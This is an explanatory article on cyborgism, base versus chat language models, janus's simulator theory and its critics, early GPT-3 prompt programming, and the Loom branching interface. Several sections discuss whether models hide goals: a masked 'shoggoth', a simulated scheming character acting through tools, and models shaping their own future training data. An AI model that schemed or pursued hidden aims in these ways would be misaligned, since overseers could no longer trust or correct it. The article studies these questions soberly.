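# Cyborgism and research workflows built on base language models

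## Base models, chat models and the simulator view

Cyborgism is a proposal to speed up AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers would steer language models by hand instead of delegating work to autonomous AI agents. Nicholas Kees Dupuis and the pseudonymous researcher janus published the idea in the essay *Cyborgism* in February 2023. The person supplies the goals, the judgement and the memory of where an argument is heading, while the model supplies many possible continuations of a text. The proposal depends on base models, which are language models trained only to predict the next piece of text. Most people know only chat models such as ChatGPT, which have had further training to answer as an assistant. Dupuis and janus argued that this further training limits what users can get from a model and also moves the model towards having goals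 of its own. Both claims rest on an account of how base models work.

### How a base model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. The text that a user supplies is the prompt. Generation is a loop:

1. The prompt goes into the model as a sequence of tokens.
2. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
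3. A sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities.
4. The program appends the token to the prompt, and the loop starts again with the longer text.

Text generated this way is a continuation. The trained network performs only the second step, and ordinary software does the rest.

The softmax function converts scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called temperature, the probability of token $i$ is

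$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the prompt is "The ship sailed into the" and, to keep the arithmetic short, only three tokens are possible.

| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| port | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| storm | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| fog | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Halving the temperature raises the odds of "port" over "fog" from about 7 to 1 to about 55 to 1. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks the top token every time, and above 1 the probabilities become more even. The user sets the temperature, and changing it does not affect the model's scores. At a temperature of 1, repeated runs from the same prompt soon diverge, because once one run has drawn "storm", every later step in that run starts from a text about a ship in a storm.

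Training uses the same probabilities but no sampling. The model assigns probabilities to the next token in an existing passage and receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. In the example at T = 1, the penalty is 0.41 if the original text reads "port" and 2.41 if it reads "fog". Developers reduce the penalty by making small adjustments to the network's parameters over an enormous number of passages. When several continuations are plausible, a model keeps its average penalty lowest by giving each one the probability with which it really occurs, so a good base model stays uncertain wherever the continuation is uncertain. The model's own output plays no part in training. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) notes that the model learns a distribution it cannot affect, and so has no incentive to model the consequences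 of what it produces.

### What post-training changes

A base model continues documents, and a document can begin with a question. Given only the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?", a base model might continue with "What is the capital of New Zealand? What is the capital of Fiji?", as a quiz sheet would. In another run, it might produce a forum reply that guesses Sydney, because people write that too. A chat model would reply that the capital is Canberra. The base model may well have learned the same fact, but it will output it only when the preceding text makes that answer a likely continuation.

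To get the text they want from a base model, users write the opening of a document that would naturally continue with that text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe an early way of getting an assistant from a base model. The prompt contained fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully, followed by the new request. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) applies the method to imitating people on Reddit. Its prompt consists of the thread's title, the original post and the replies so far, each under its writer's user name. It ends with the name of the person to imitate and a colon, and contains no instructions.

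Post-training replaces this set-up work with a default. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting its parameters so that the assistant's replies better fit their preferences. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they have people rate the model's own replies and then make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Unlike in the earlier training, a reply can score well for being helpful or correct even if it is not the most likely text, and training usually applies only to the assistant's turns. Post-training also tends to narrow the range of the model's outputs.

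A chat model can still continue a document as a base model would. Chat software normally wraps each turn in formatting that marks who is speaking. Marks and colleagues left this formatting out and gave the chat model Claude Opus 4.6 only the plain text "Please write me a poem about cats". Instead of writing a poem, the model treated the request as a string inside a Jupyter notebook, a file format that mixes code with notes. It closed the brackets and filled in the file's metadata, including the Python version number.

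### The argument of "Simulators"

In September 2022 janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published the essay "Simulators", which gave base-model users much of their vocabulary. Writers on AI risk had mostly reasoned about agents, which choose actions to reach a goal, though they had also considered oracles, which answer questions truthfully, and genies, which carry out commands. After long use of OpenAI's base model GPT-3, janus argued that it fit none of these types. GPT-3 would continue a careful proof or a crank's pamphlet equally well, and it would write a false statement if one fit the document.

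The essay's central distinction is between the model and what appears in its text. A simulator is a rule that takes the current state of a text and gives probabilities for the next state. A simulacrum is a character or process that unfolds in the text under that rule. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics are bad at the subject, although those laws governed every movement of the student's pen. Similarly, a wrong answer in GPT-3's output may reflect the character who gave it, and a different prompt may produce a character who answers correctly. A single text can contain several simulacra with opposed aims, and some simulacra, such as a weather log, have no aims.

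janus concluded from this separation that the simulator itself has no goals, or at least that its training gives it no reason to acquire any. Part of the argument is that a predictor can continue the speech of agents with any objective and any level of competence up to the predictor's own limits, which janus called the prediction orthogonality thesis. The model can predict well whether or not its characters succeed. A scene in which an ambitious villain overlooks something and falls is as good a prediction as one in which the villain wins, if such stories usually go that way.

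GPT-3's training scores each prediction against a token that is already in the training text. No output ever scored better because of its later effects, so training puts no pressure on the model to produce text for its effects. Describing GPT-3 as an agent that wants to predict text can therefore mislead, because such an agent would have reasons to make the world's text easier to predict, to improve itself and to avoid being switched off.

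This conclusion holds only insofar as training produces a network that does what the objective rewards, and janus left open whether a network with some other aim might score just as well. It also applies only to the network, not to its outputs. The network can still simulate a character that schemes, and that character would do real damage if somebody connected the text to tools that act on the world.

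### Objections from the nature of prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, made the best-known objection to the simulator view in April 2023. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he argued that predicting a text is generally harder than producing it. For example, the internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a model has to factor the product to predict the primes. Similarly, researchers can run an experiment and report what happened, while a model has to predict the result before reading it. A person can make up nonsense words with almost no effort, but a model would need an extraordinary grasp of that person's mind to give the next nonsense word a 20% chance.

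Yudkowsky concluded that GPTs are "not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors". He argued that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement past the level of the people who wrote the text. He also argued that a network that does well at it need not think like those people, just as an actress who correctly guesses which mistakes a character will make is not herself prone to them.

Readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that its examples show that the training task is prediction, but its conclusion is about what the trained network is. Another reply was that people use "GPT" for two things, only one of which is rightly called a simulator. The definition of a simulator in janus's essay depends on repeated sampling. On that reading, the simulation is the text changing step by step, and the network may work out each step by any method, including problem-solving unlike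 anything the speaking character would be thinking.

This reply preserves the simulator view by narrowing its claim. If the view describes only how the text behaves, and not how the network works, it cannot be used to show that a base model could never exceed human ability or that the model contains nothing resembling a plan. The narrower view is almost as useful for steering a text, because it helps to know that the model will continue in the direction the document seems to be going. But preferring base models because they are safer requires the stronger claim about how the network works, and Yudkowsky's objection still applies to that claim.

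Another criticism challenges the premise that a model cannot affect its own training data. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* gives the example of a model that finds an especially good way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation from conversations with the model and repeat it in papers and blogs, which become training text. If the next model contains or discovers the computation that produced the explanation, training strengthens it. Over several generations, training purely for prediction could therefore favour computations that had shifted the world's writing towards their own outputs. The mechanism is coherent, and it becomes more plausible as models write more of the internet. But it is a thought experiment with no measurements behind it. It also describes selection across successive models, so it gives no reason to think that a single base model pursues anything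 while it generates a page.

Training also optimizes the network, to a small extent, for more than predicting the next token. The network reuses its computations on earlier tokens when it predicts later ones, so training shapes the early computations to be useful for those later predictions. This is a kind of preparation, but for text that someone else has already written.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* questions whether the task a system was trained on shows what kind of thing it is. Alexander is replying to people who dismiss AI systems as mere predictors, and he says they confuse levels. At the level where an AI predicts tokens, a human brain predicts its next sensations, and nobody thinks that settles what humans are. The same point counts against arguing that base models must lack goals because they learned by prediction,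 so whether they have goals has to be settled by examining the models.

### Tests on base models and chat models

Marks and colleagues report one test that bears directly on goals. They wrote a message in which a user offers two tasks and lets a coin toss decide between them. In one version, heads meant answering a question about the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text stopped just before the user announced the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model, continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers then paired each of five tasks that this model prefers with each of five that it avoids, and swapped the sides of the coin, for 50 versions in all. The chat model leaned strongly towards the outcomes it preferred, while the base model Anthropic built it from typically gave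 each side about 50%.

This is what janus's account predicts for the base model, since a coin flipped in a story should land fairly. But the researchers chose the tasks by the *chat* model's preferences, so the test shows only that the base model lacks those preferences, and it could still have others. The test also covers only one pair of models.

The result is more awkward for the chat model, because the simulator view has an extension meant to cover such models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators*, Alexander says he had thought ChatGPT had stopped simulating and become something like an oracle or a genie. He adopted the extended view after reading the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who described ChatGPT as a GPT model simulating one character, the Helpful, Harmless and Honest Assistant. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) later argued that this character started out nearly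 empty. The original training text contained no such assistant, so the model had to predict what one would be like, and later models fill the gap with what people have since written about AI assistants.

Marks and colleagues call their version the persona selection model, and they are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour it explains. They set out a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", a shapeless monster from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. In between, post-training might add a simple router that picks whichever character best serves some aim, even if no character has that aim. The cat-poem test fits the operating-system view, since outside a dialogue the chat model went back to continuing files. The coin test fits that view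 poorly, because the Assistant's preferences still shaped the text even though the Assistant was not speaking and the coin flip was not its decision.

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for a different kind of change, from simulating a character to acting as one. They measured entropy, the spread of the model's next-token probabilities, which in the ship example is 0.83 at a temperature of 1 and 0.44 at 0.5. They gave the chat model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers to 20 prompts, some written by it and some by four other chat models. Its predictions were markedly more confident on its own answers, and even more confident when the text was in the assistant's turn. The matching base model showed almost no difference between the chat model's answers and the others. To check whether Llama's answers were simply easy to predict, the researchers repeated the test with five chat models reading one another's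 answers, and each model's predictions were most confident on its own writing.

In a second experiment, on planning, the researchers gave the models open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The chat model's topic was largely fixed before its first token, and forcing it to begin with a different food made its later predictions less certain. In the base model, a forced opening made later predictions more certain, presumably because the topic had still been open.

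On this evidence, the simulator description fits base models better than chat models. It is less clear how far post-training turns a simulator into an agent. Asvin G. and Lindsey followed the open model OLMo-3 32B through its training and found no self-recognition in the base version. Self-recognition appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only in the assistant's turn. Training on pairs of better and worse replies then extended it to other text, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers strengthened it. The first two of these stages used replies collected beforehand, so self-recognition arose before the model had been trained on the results of its own output.

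That allows a simpler explanation than agency. Base models already become more confident after a run of unsurprising tokens, and heavy training on the assistant's turns could strengthen this tendency until it looks like self-recognition. Asvin G. and Lindsey raise this possibility themselves, and they used simple prompts and models much less capable than frontier ones. For a user who wants a simulator in janus's sense, the OLMo results matter because they show how early the change begins. One round of supervised fine-tuning was enough to make the model treat the assistant's words differently from everyone else's.

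## Prompting base models, from GPT-3 fiction to prompt programming

Users steer a base model by writing the opening of a document, but most openings could belong to many different documents. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) write in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that the model's probabilities cover the ways *any* person could continue the prompt, not only the ways one particular person would. A good prompt therefore has to make the wanted continuation plausible and the unwanted ones implausible.

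### From a bare request to a framed document

Reynolds and McDonell show this with a single French sentence. Their first prompt is the instruction "Translate French to English:" followed by the sentence. GPT-3's most common failure was to continue with another sentence in French. That is a reasonable prediction, because someone who pastes in French text for translation often pastes in more than one sentence. They then tighten the prompt in steps:

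1. A line break after the French sentence makes English more likely, but a French passage can run over several lines.
2. Changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English" tells the reader that there is only one sentence.
3. Quotation marks show where the sentence ends, although a French passage might itself contain quoted dialogue.
4. The label "French:" before the sentence and the label "English:" on the next line leave almost nothing that could plausibly follow except a translation.

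Another version turns the request into narrative. It presents the French phrase, adds that a masterful translator flawlessly translates it into English, and ends with a colon. This wording sets the format and implies that the translation will be good. A base model may not produce its best output unless the prompt suggests good work, and a prompt full of typing errors tends to get a poorly written continuation.

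Open-ended tasks need more framing, because the user cannot list everything a good answer should do. Reynolds and McDonell warn that directly asking GPT-3 to explain a subject thoroughly and simply and to point out mistakes might produce a comic dialogue in which one speaker, increasingly exasperated, keeps telling the other that they are wrong. They recommend writing a conversation between a teacher and a student instead, since readers already expect a teacher to do these things. They call a stand-in like the teacher a memetic proxy.

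The same approach works for research questions. Suppose a researcher wants objections to a plan in which one AI system checks the work of another. Given only "List the main objections to this plan", a base model might continue with "Give reasons for your answer (10 marks)", as on an exam paper. The researcher could instead write the headline and first paragraph of a magazine interview with an engineer who has spent ten years auditing such systems. They would then add a question with a careful, specific answer, a second question about the plan's weaknesses, and the engineer's name followed by a colon. The first paragraph establishes the engineer's expertise, the sample answer sets the length and tone, and the name prompts the model to continue with the engineer's reply. A researcher who wants several people to disagree could use a comment thread, and one who wants a list of faults and their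 causes could use the troubleshooting chapter of a manual. In an appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus describes working this way on alignment, placing a concept in a story, a comment thread, an instruction manual or a collection of quotes and letting the model continue the text.

A frame controls the kind of document but leaves much of its content open. One of Reynolds and McDonell's templates tells a story about an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer a question. They used it to ask what humankind should do to ensure that artificial general intelligence is aligned. GPT-3 first specified someone who had thought a lot about AI and its alignment, then named Elon Musk, a celebrity who is a plausible choice in a story whether or not he is the best person to ask. It went on to describe the surprise of the narrator, who had expected a philosopher or a computer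 scientist.

### The first experiments, summer 2020

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and gave a limited number of people access to a test version, including Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had already generated poetry with the smaller GPT-2. Gwern had needed to train GPT-2 further on a collection of poetry to get reliable poems, but GPT-3 did at least as well with only a prompt. In June Gwern began trying GPT-3 on poems, parodies, puns and dialogues, and published a large collection of the results with advice on prompting. Reynolds and McDonell call this the most comprehensive survey of GPT-3's capabilities.

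Gwern measured progress by how many outputs a person had to read to find one worth showing. It took 50 to 100 poems with the largest GPT-2, and about five, or even three, with GPT-3. These are estimates by one enthusiast, who both wrote the prompts and judged the poems. The GPT-3 figure also leaves out the effort of finding a prompt that worked well.

Gwern's main advice was to imagine that a person had already written the desired text and ask how its first few sentences would read. To get a simple summary, for example, a user could say that a second grader had asked what the passage meant, and then write the start of the reply. When Gwern asked for literary parodies, GPT-3 kept switching to short reviews of famous novels or to fan fiction with self-indulgent prefaces. Gwern solved this by writing the first two or three sentences of a parody by hand. GPT-3 completed that parody and then produced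 dozens more.

Most people could not use OpenAI's test version, and janus could reach GPT-3 that summer only through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game in which the player types actions and the model narrates the results. In *Cyborgism*, janus recalls spending hours a day on it, soon dropping the game's turn-taking and letting the model write with few interruptions. janus set up stories and what the essay calls historical simulations, which began from the people and outlook of some past period. Over the first month or two, these gradually became surrealism, science fiction and psychological horror. The historical personalities often remained, partly because janus regenerated, cut short or edited any continuation that damaged them.

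Some of this drift may have come from the game. AI Dungeon's developers had trained their version of GPT-3 further on text adventures, so it was not strictly a base model, and users often had to work to stop it from writing adventure scenes. janus judged GPT-3 too erratic at that stage for directed intellectual work, but noticed that the first continuation was usually far worse than the best of several, and that one prompt often produced more than one continuation worth pursuing. AI Dungeon took about 15 seconds for each new attempt and could not store alternatives side by side, which led janus to build Loom, an interface for branching text.

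### Whether examples teach a task or identify it

OpenAI's own paper on GPT-3 had relied instead on few-shot prompts, which contain several solved examples of a task followed by a new case. A zero-shot prompt contains no examples. GPT-3 scored higher with more examples, and many readers concluded that it was learning the tasks from the prompt. Reynolds and McDonell argued that this could not be the main explanation for a task such as translation, because a few sentence pairs cannot teach anyone the vocabulary and grammar of French. In their view, GPT-3 must already have learned to translate during training, and the examples mostly indicate which of its abilities to use, a process they call task location. If they are right, a prompt that identifies the task clearly should do nearly as well without examples.

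Reynolds and McDonell tested this on French-to-English translation with Babbage and Curie, two smaller versions of GPT-3. The table gives BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation. It includes OpenAI's published scores and Reynolds and McDonell's attempt to reproduce them.

| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
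| OpenAI's format, published scores | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's format, reproduced | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Labels "French:" and "English:" | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the two labels alone scored higher than OpenAI's format with ten examples, and adding ten examples to the labels raised their score by only 0.1. Adding a single example lowered the labels' score on both models. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and found that the model had treated the example as an earlier part of the same narrative, so content from the example leaked into the translation.

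The results are less favourable to their argument on Babbage, where the labels alone scored slightly below OpenAI's format with ten examples. The reproduction is also a weak baseline. With one example, it scored 7 to 10 points below OpenAI's published figures for the same format, possibly because OpenAI had changed its service or used settings it did not report. None of the new prompts matched OpenAI's published scores with 64 examples. The experiment shows that a clumsy prompt can make a model seem much less capable than it is, but it does not show that many examples add nothing beyond identifying the task.

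Reynolds and McDonell suggested a way to settle whether examples only locate a task the model has already learned. In many of the failures with OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, the model produced more French or a row of underscores, like the blanks on a worksheet, instead of a bad translation. If examples only locate the task, removing these cases should bring the scores with 0 and 64 examples much closer together. They did not run this analysis, and they tested only translation, which is common in ordinary web text. If a user invents a new code, the model has no existing skill to locate, so the prompt may need examples to convey the rule. Reynolds and McDonell also recommend examples for unusual formats, with enough context to show that each example stands alone.

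### Written-out reasoning before 2022

GPT-3 often failed at arithmetic when it had to give the answer immediately. By July 2020, users had found that it could solve some of the same problems if a character in a dialogue worked through them step by step. The Twitter user KaryoKleptid posted AI Dungeon conversations in which GPT-3 split mathematical problems into parts and checked possible answers one at a time.

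Zachary Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020) records a longer attempt, including its mistakes. The task was to add up a list by repeatedly removing the first number and adding it to a running total. Robertson first asked the model for a method. Its first answer began by taking an item from an empty list, but after some questioning it produced something usable. Robertson then ran two AI Dungeon sessions, one to separate the first number from the rest and the other to do the addition. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the running total went correctly from 9 to 12, 16 and 21, with two retries when the model gave no answer. The model made errors with larger numbers. It gave 455 plus 38 as 483, and Robertson explained that it had failed to carry. It got the next two sums right and then gave 115 plus 23 as 1,241.

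Robertson contributed a lot to the result by rejecting the unworkable method, moving results between the sessions and correcting errors. One reader warned that the most widely shared demonstrations would be those in which the human's work was hardest to see. Another pasted the opening question into AI Dungeon and got a different answer, followed by increasingly confused ones. Robertson replied that nobody would get the same results without copying the saved session, and that the reader might have given up too soon. The post shows that GPT-3 could sometimes carry out such a procedure with help, but gives little idea how often.

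Reynolds and McDonell reasoned that writing out the steps should help because a model that has to give the answer in its first token must fit all the computation into one pass through the network. If the model produces intermediate steps first, each step becomes part of the prompt and can feed into the next. To avoid guiding the model by hand, they proposed adding a general phrase such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps". They also advised against letting the model state an answer early, because it would then tend to justify that answer in the reasoning that followed. To collect the answer, their program checked after each token how likely the words "Thus, the correct answer is" were to come next, and inserted them where the probability peaked.

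Their own demonstration shows that written steps can still be wrong. GPT-3 was asked to find f(f(3)), given f(x) = x × x. It correctly stated that f(3) is 9, but concluded that f(f(3)) is 27. The answer is 81, and the paper prints GPT-3's working without noting the mistake.

The technique became widely known in 2022, when researchers tested it systematically under the name chain-of-thought prompting. Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the paper behind that name came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, which suggests to him that companies may be unable to evaluate a model's capabilities reliably before releasing it. The AI Dungeon conversations shorten the delay to about two months but support the same point, because players of the game found the ability after release. Researchers still disagree about how much the answer depends on the written steps. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI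 Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), which discusses much later models, describes a study in which removing half of the written reasoning barely reduced performance.

### Drift, loops and compounding mistakes

Each continuation becomes part of the prompt, so a base model also builds on its own mistakes. *Cyborgism* gives the example of a wrong answer to a question, which makes more wrong answers likely because the document now looks like one that contains them. Good passages improve later text in the same way, but one brilliant sentence usually can't make up for a piece of nonsense.

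Simple arithmetic shows why long unsupervised texts rarely stay on course. If each paragraph has a probability q of containing a derailing mistake, the chance that n paragraphs avoid one is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If each paragraph has a 5% risk of such a mistake, only about 36% of 20-paragraph texts contain none. In the other 64%, the risk rises after the first mistake. Long texts also drifted because GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at once. The opening that set up the document eventually fell outside that limit, and only the recent text could keep the model on the subject.

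Loops come from the same feedback. Each repetition of a sentence makes another more likely, and at a temperature of zero the model keeps repeating once repetition is the most likely continuation. Short or unusual prompts make loops more common, probably because the model has no strong alternative to repeating itself. When one user put the f(f(3)) question to the Expert Generator, the mathematician John von Neumann appeared in the resulting story and stared silently at the narrator every time the narrator asked. A higher temperature makes loops easier to break but also makes random errors more likely, which is a poor tradeoff when the question has one right answer.

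Better framing does not fix every failure. Gwern and other users tried many prompts to make GPT-3 rhyme and had little success beyond common rhymes it had memorised. Gwern attributed this to the model receiving tokens instead of letters, so that two words that sound alike may have nothing in common in its input. The evidence for this is indirect, but putting spaces between letters improved GPT-3's performance on anagrams.

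To limit derailment, Reynolds and McDonell suggested templates that alternate fixed text with short blanks for the model to fill, as in the Expert Generator. The fixed text brings the document back to its purpose before a mistake can spread far. This works when the user knows the document's structure in advance, which is rarely true of a story or an unfinished argument. In AI Dungeon, janus read each continuation as it appeared and discarded the bad ones before they could influence later text.

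## Loom and tree-structured text generation

AI Dungeon kept only one version of each adventure, so players who wanted to compare alternatives needed a workaround. In a blog post quoted in *Multiverse Writing*, janus describes duplicating an adventure before trying something else. The copies didn't record where they diverged, so even a few branches produced a "confusing profusion of adventures".

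janus wanted to see several continuations at once, to keep every branch without saving it by hand, and to edit the whole prompt as one document instead of action by action. According to *Preface to "Simulacra and Simulation"*, the introduction to a printed collection of janus's essays, Loom followed once OpenAI had given janus direct access to GPT-3. janus made it for personal use and warned early testers that it was neither user-friendly nor documented.

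### Nodes, paths and prompts

Loom stores text as a tree. Loom's *glossary / ontology* describes a node as holding a segment of text, with children that hold alternative continuations of it. Every node has one parent, except the root, where the text begins. The segments along the path from the root to the selected node read as an ordinary linear document.

Loom prompts the model with the last 6,000 characters of the current path, or roughly 1,500 tokens of English, which left room for a continuation within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. Text on other branches never reaches the model, so a user can develop two incompatible versions of an argument in the same file without either affecting the other.

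This structure supplies the features that AI Dungeon lacked. Loom asks the model for several continuations of the path and attaches each one as a child. The children stay in the tree until the user deletes them, and the user can save the whole tree as a file. The reading view shows the path as a single text in which the user can change anything, including the model's words. The work is a loop:

1. The user selects a node and generates several continuations.
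2. The user reads them.
3. The user chooses one, or rejects them all and generates more.
4. The user edits the chosen text, for example by cutting a weak ending or adding a sentence.
5. The edited path becomes the next prompt.

A researcher who wants objections to a plan might write an interview with an engineer who audits AI systems and generate four versions of the engineer's reply. The engineer might complain about cost in the first, repeat the question in the second, digress into an anecdote in the third, and point out in the fourth that the checking system could share the blind spots of the system it checks. The researcher chooses the fourth. If its first two sentences are good and its third is nonsense, the researcher can branch from the end of the second. Loom then splits the node there, keeps the nonsense on its own branch, and generates new text from the good part. The complaint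 about cost also stays in the tree in case it turns out to matter.

If a user rewrites an early node of a Loom tree in place, the continuations below it remain, although the model generated them from the old wording. The public code, *loom* by socketteer, has a command that saves the edit as a new sibling node instead, which keeps both wordings. The user can also select a single token in the text and step through the alternatives to it.

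The *Preface* describes *Prophecies*, a piece that janus composed this way. It consists of dated quotations about language and machines. Most of the quotations with past dates are real, though GPT wrote some of them, and GPT also wrote the ones set in the future. janus chose the real texts, generated candidates for the rest and used Loom to sort through them. *Prophecies* has since gained real quotations from years that were still in the future when it was first written.

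### How much of the tree a person sees

If every node has N children, a tree of depth d has

$$N^d$$

possible endings. With four continuations per node and a depth of six, that is 4,096. A user who follows a single path generates four continuations, picks one, generates four more, and so on, reading only 4 × 6 = 24 continuations. At 100 tokens each, that comes to 2,400 generated tokens for a finished passage of 600. Filling in the whole tree would take 5,460 nodes and 546,000 tokens.

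The user, however, has compared only four of the 4,096 possible endings, and all four follow from the same five earlier choices. Each of the three continuations rejected in the first round could have led to 1,024 other endings that the model never generated. This matters most when a continuation starts badly but would lead to a better line of thought than the alternatives. The user can return to saved branches, but will do so only if something prompts a second look.

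Instead of choosing a continuation after each round, a person could generate several rounds first, but would then have much more to read. With four continuations at each branch, two rounds produce 20. In practice, the reader's time limits the search long before the number of possible texts does.

### What branching costs

For every token in a prompt, the model computes intermediate results that it uses when predicting later tokens. These results depend only on the text up to that point, so all continuations of one prompt can share them. Suppose a user wants eight continuations of 100 tokens each from a 4,000-token prompt. If the system processes the prompt once, it handles 4,000 + 8 × 100 = 4,800 tokens. If it reprocesses the prompt for each continuation, it handles 8 × 4,100 = 32,800 tokens, nearly seven times as many.

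The difference grows over a session. The table adds the earlier case of six rounds with four continuations each, again starting from a 4,000-token prompt.

| How the system treats the prompt | One round of eight | Six rounds of four |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputes it for every continuation | 32,800 | 104,400 |
| Computes it once per round | 4,800 | 27,900 |
| Also keeps the results between rounds | 4,800 | 6,400 |

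These are counts of processed tokens, and the saving in time or money is usually smaller. A model can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but generates new ones one at a time, so a generated token tends to be slower and more expensive. Editing also reduces the saving, because changing a word near the top of the document forces the system to recompute everything after it, while branching near the end leaves almost all the earlier work usable.

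Gwern proposed a different way to save computation in *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*. Players of a text adventure would share one public tree and choose from options the model had already written. The model would run only when a player wanted to leave the stored branches, and players would vote the best options up. This suits a game in which thousands of people start from the same scene. It would help a researcher much less, since few other people are likely to want to continue the same unfinished argument.

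### The block multiverse view

Generated continuations are samples, so a handful of them gives only a rough idea of what the model considers likely. Loom's "block multiverse" view displays the probabilities themselves. Each possible next token appears as a block, with the tokens that could follow it as smaller blocks alongside. The size of a block is the probability of the whole path that leads to it, which is the product of the token probabilities along the way:

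$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}p(t_k\mid \text{prompt},t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

In the ship example at a temperature of 1, the blocks for "port", "storm" and "fog" would be 665, 245 and 90 pixels tall on a display 1,000 pixels high. If the model gives "and" a probability of 0.5 after "storm", a comma 0.3 and a full stop 0.2, the block for "storm and" takes up 0.245 × 0.5 = 0.1225 of the display's height, or about 122 pixels.

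Blocks soon become too small to read. After ten tokens with a probability of one half each, a path has a size of 1/1,024, less than one pixel on this display. Clicking on a block zooms in until it fills the view, an operation called renormalizing in the software. In the example, clicking on "storm" divides the size of everything inside it by 0.245, so "and" grows from 122 pixels to 500. The relative sizes of the blocks inside "storm" stay the same, and the user can ask for more tokens from there.

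The user can also type in a real continuation, such as the next sentence of their own notes, and Loom colours its path black. This shows where the model gave the continuation a high probability and where it gave other text a higher one. Block size doesn't indicate quality, and in a discussion of an open problem the largest blocks may well lead to the most conventional answer.

*Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* treats every possible page of GPT input as a node in a network of about 10<sup>9628</sup> nodes. Each page has a link for every token that could come next, labelled with that token's probability, and generating text is a random walk along these links. A Loom tree shows a small part of this network.

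### Language models as multiverse generators

The word "multiverse" comes from an analogy with physics. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021), a workshop paper that accompanied Loom, compares text generation to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. Similarly, a prompt can be continued in many ways, and a user who keeps several continuations can follow each of them.

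Reynolds and McDonell distinguish two sources of branching. A text can develop in different ways from the same situation, which they call dynamic multiplicity. It can also leave the present situation unclear, which they call interpretational multiplicity. If a story has not revealed whether the hero's mentor is good or evil, for example, the mentor will have been a traitor all along in some continuations and a friend in others. Even among the branches with a traitor, the hero may escape in some and not in others.

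This distinction has a practical use outside fiction. If four continuations of a research note each use the word "oversight" in a different sense, the note probably doesn't make clear which sense is meant. Comparing the continuations can help the writer notice an ambiguity they missed in the original text, even if none of the continuations is worth keeping.

The paper also considers where a program should branch. Branching at fixed intervals wastes effort where only one token makes sense and the model gives it a probability above 99%. Reynolds and McDonell's adaptive method draws different tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the ship prompt would usually yield two branches, "port" and "storm", which together have a probability of 0.91. At a nearly certain token, the text would continue without branching, so the tree has long unbranched stretches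 between the points where the text could go different ways.

Five keen users tested the prototypes. Together with GPT-3, they wrote stories equivalent to thousands of pages, and three of them reported a creative freedom they had not previously imagined. They also found it easier than expected to keep a long story consistent despite GPT-3's short context, because the recent text often implied enough about past events and they could discard continuations that contradicted the rest. Reynolds and McDonell did not ask outside readers to judge the stories. They also did not compare the tree with an ordinary text editor connected to GPT-3, so the test can't show how much of the users' output was due to the tree.

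The reported difficulties are more informative about design. When generating text was easy but editing it was hard, users became passive and relied almost entirely on the model's output. Flaws in the interface could also damage their sense that the work was their own. Users kept a separate file open for passages they wanted to save, so the developers added notes that stood outside the tree. They also let a node have several parents, so that separate storylines could converge or loop back in time. The documented version of Loom instead gives each node one parent, which makes the prompt unambiguous because there is only one route back to the root.

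One reader of janus's original essay on the multiverse idea objected that the idea describes a chess engine equally well. A chess engine also scores many possible moves at each step. The softmax function that language models use could turn those scores into probabilities, and the possible games would split into finer and finer branches. The reader suspected that the comparison seems profound for language models mainly because people read so much meaning into text.

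The objection is right about the mathematics, since branching follows from repeated choice among options and is not special to language. Text differs from chess in that it often leaves the current situation open, but so does poker, where players cannot see one another's cards. The physical analogy is also loose, because the branches of a text exist only if somebody generates them.

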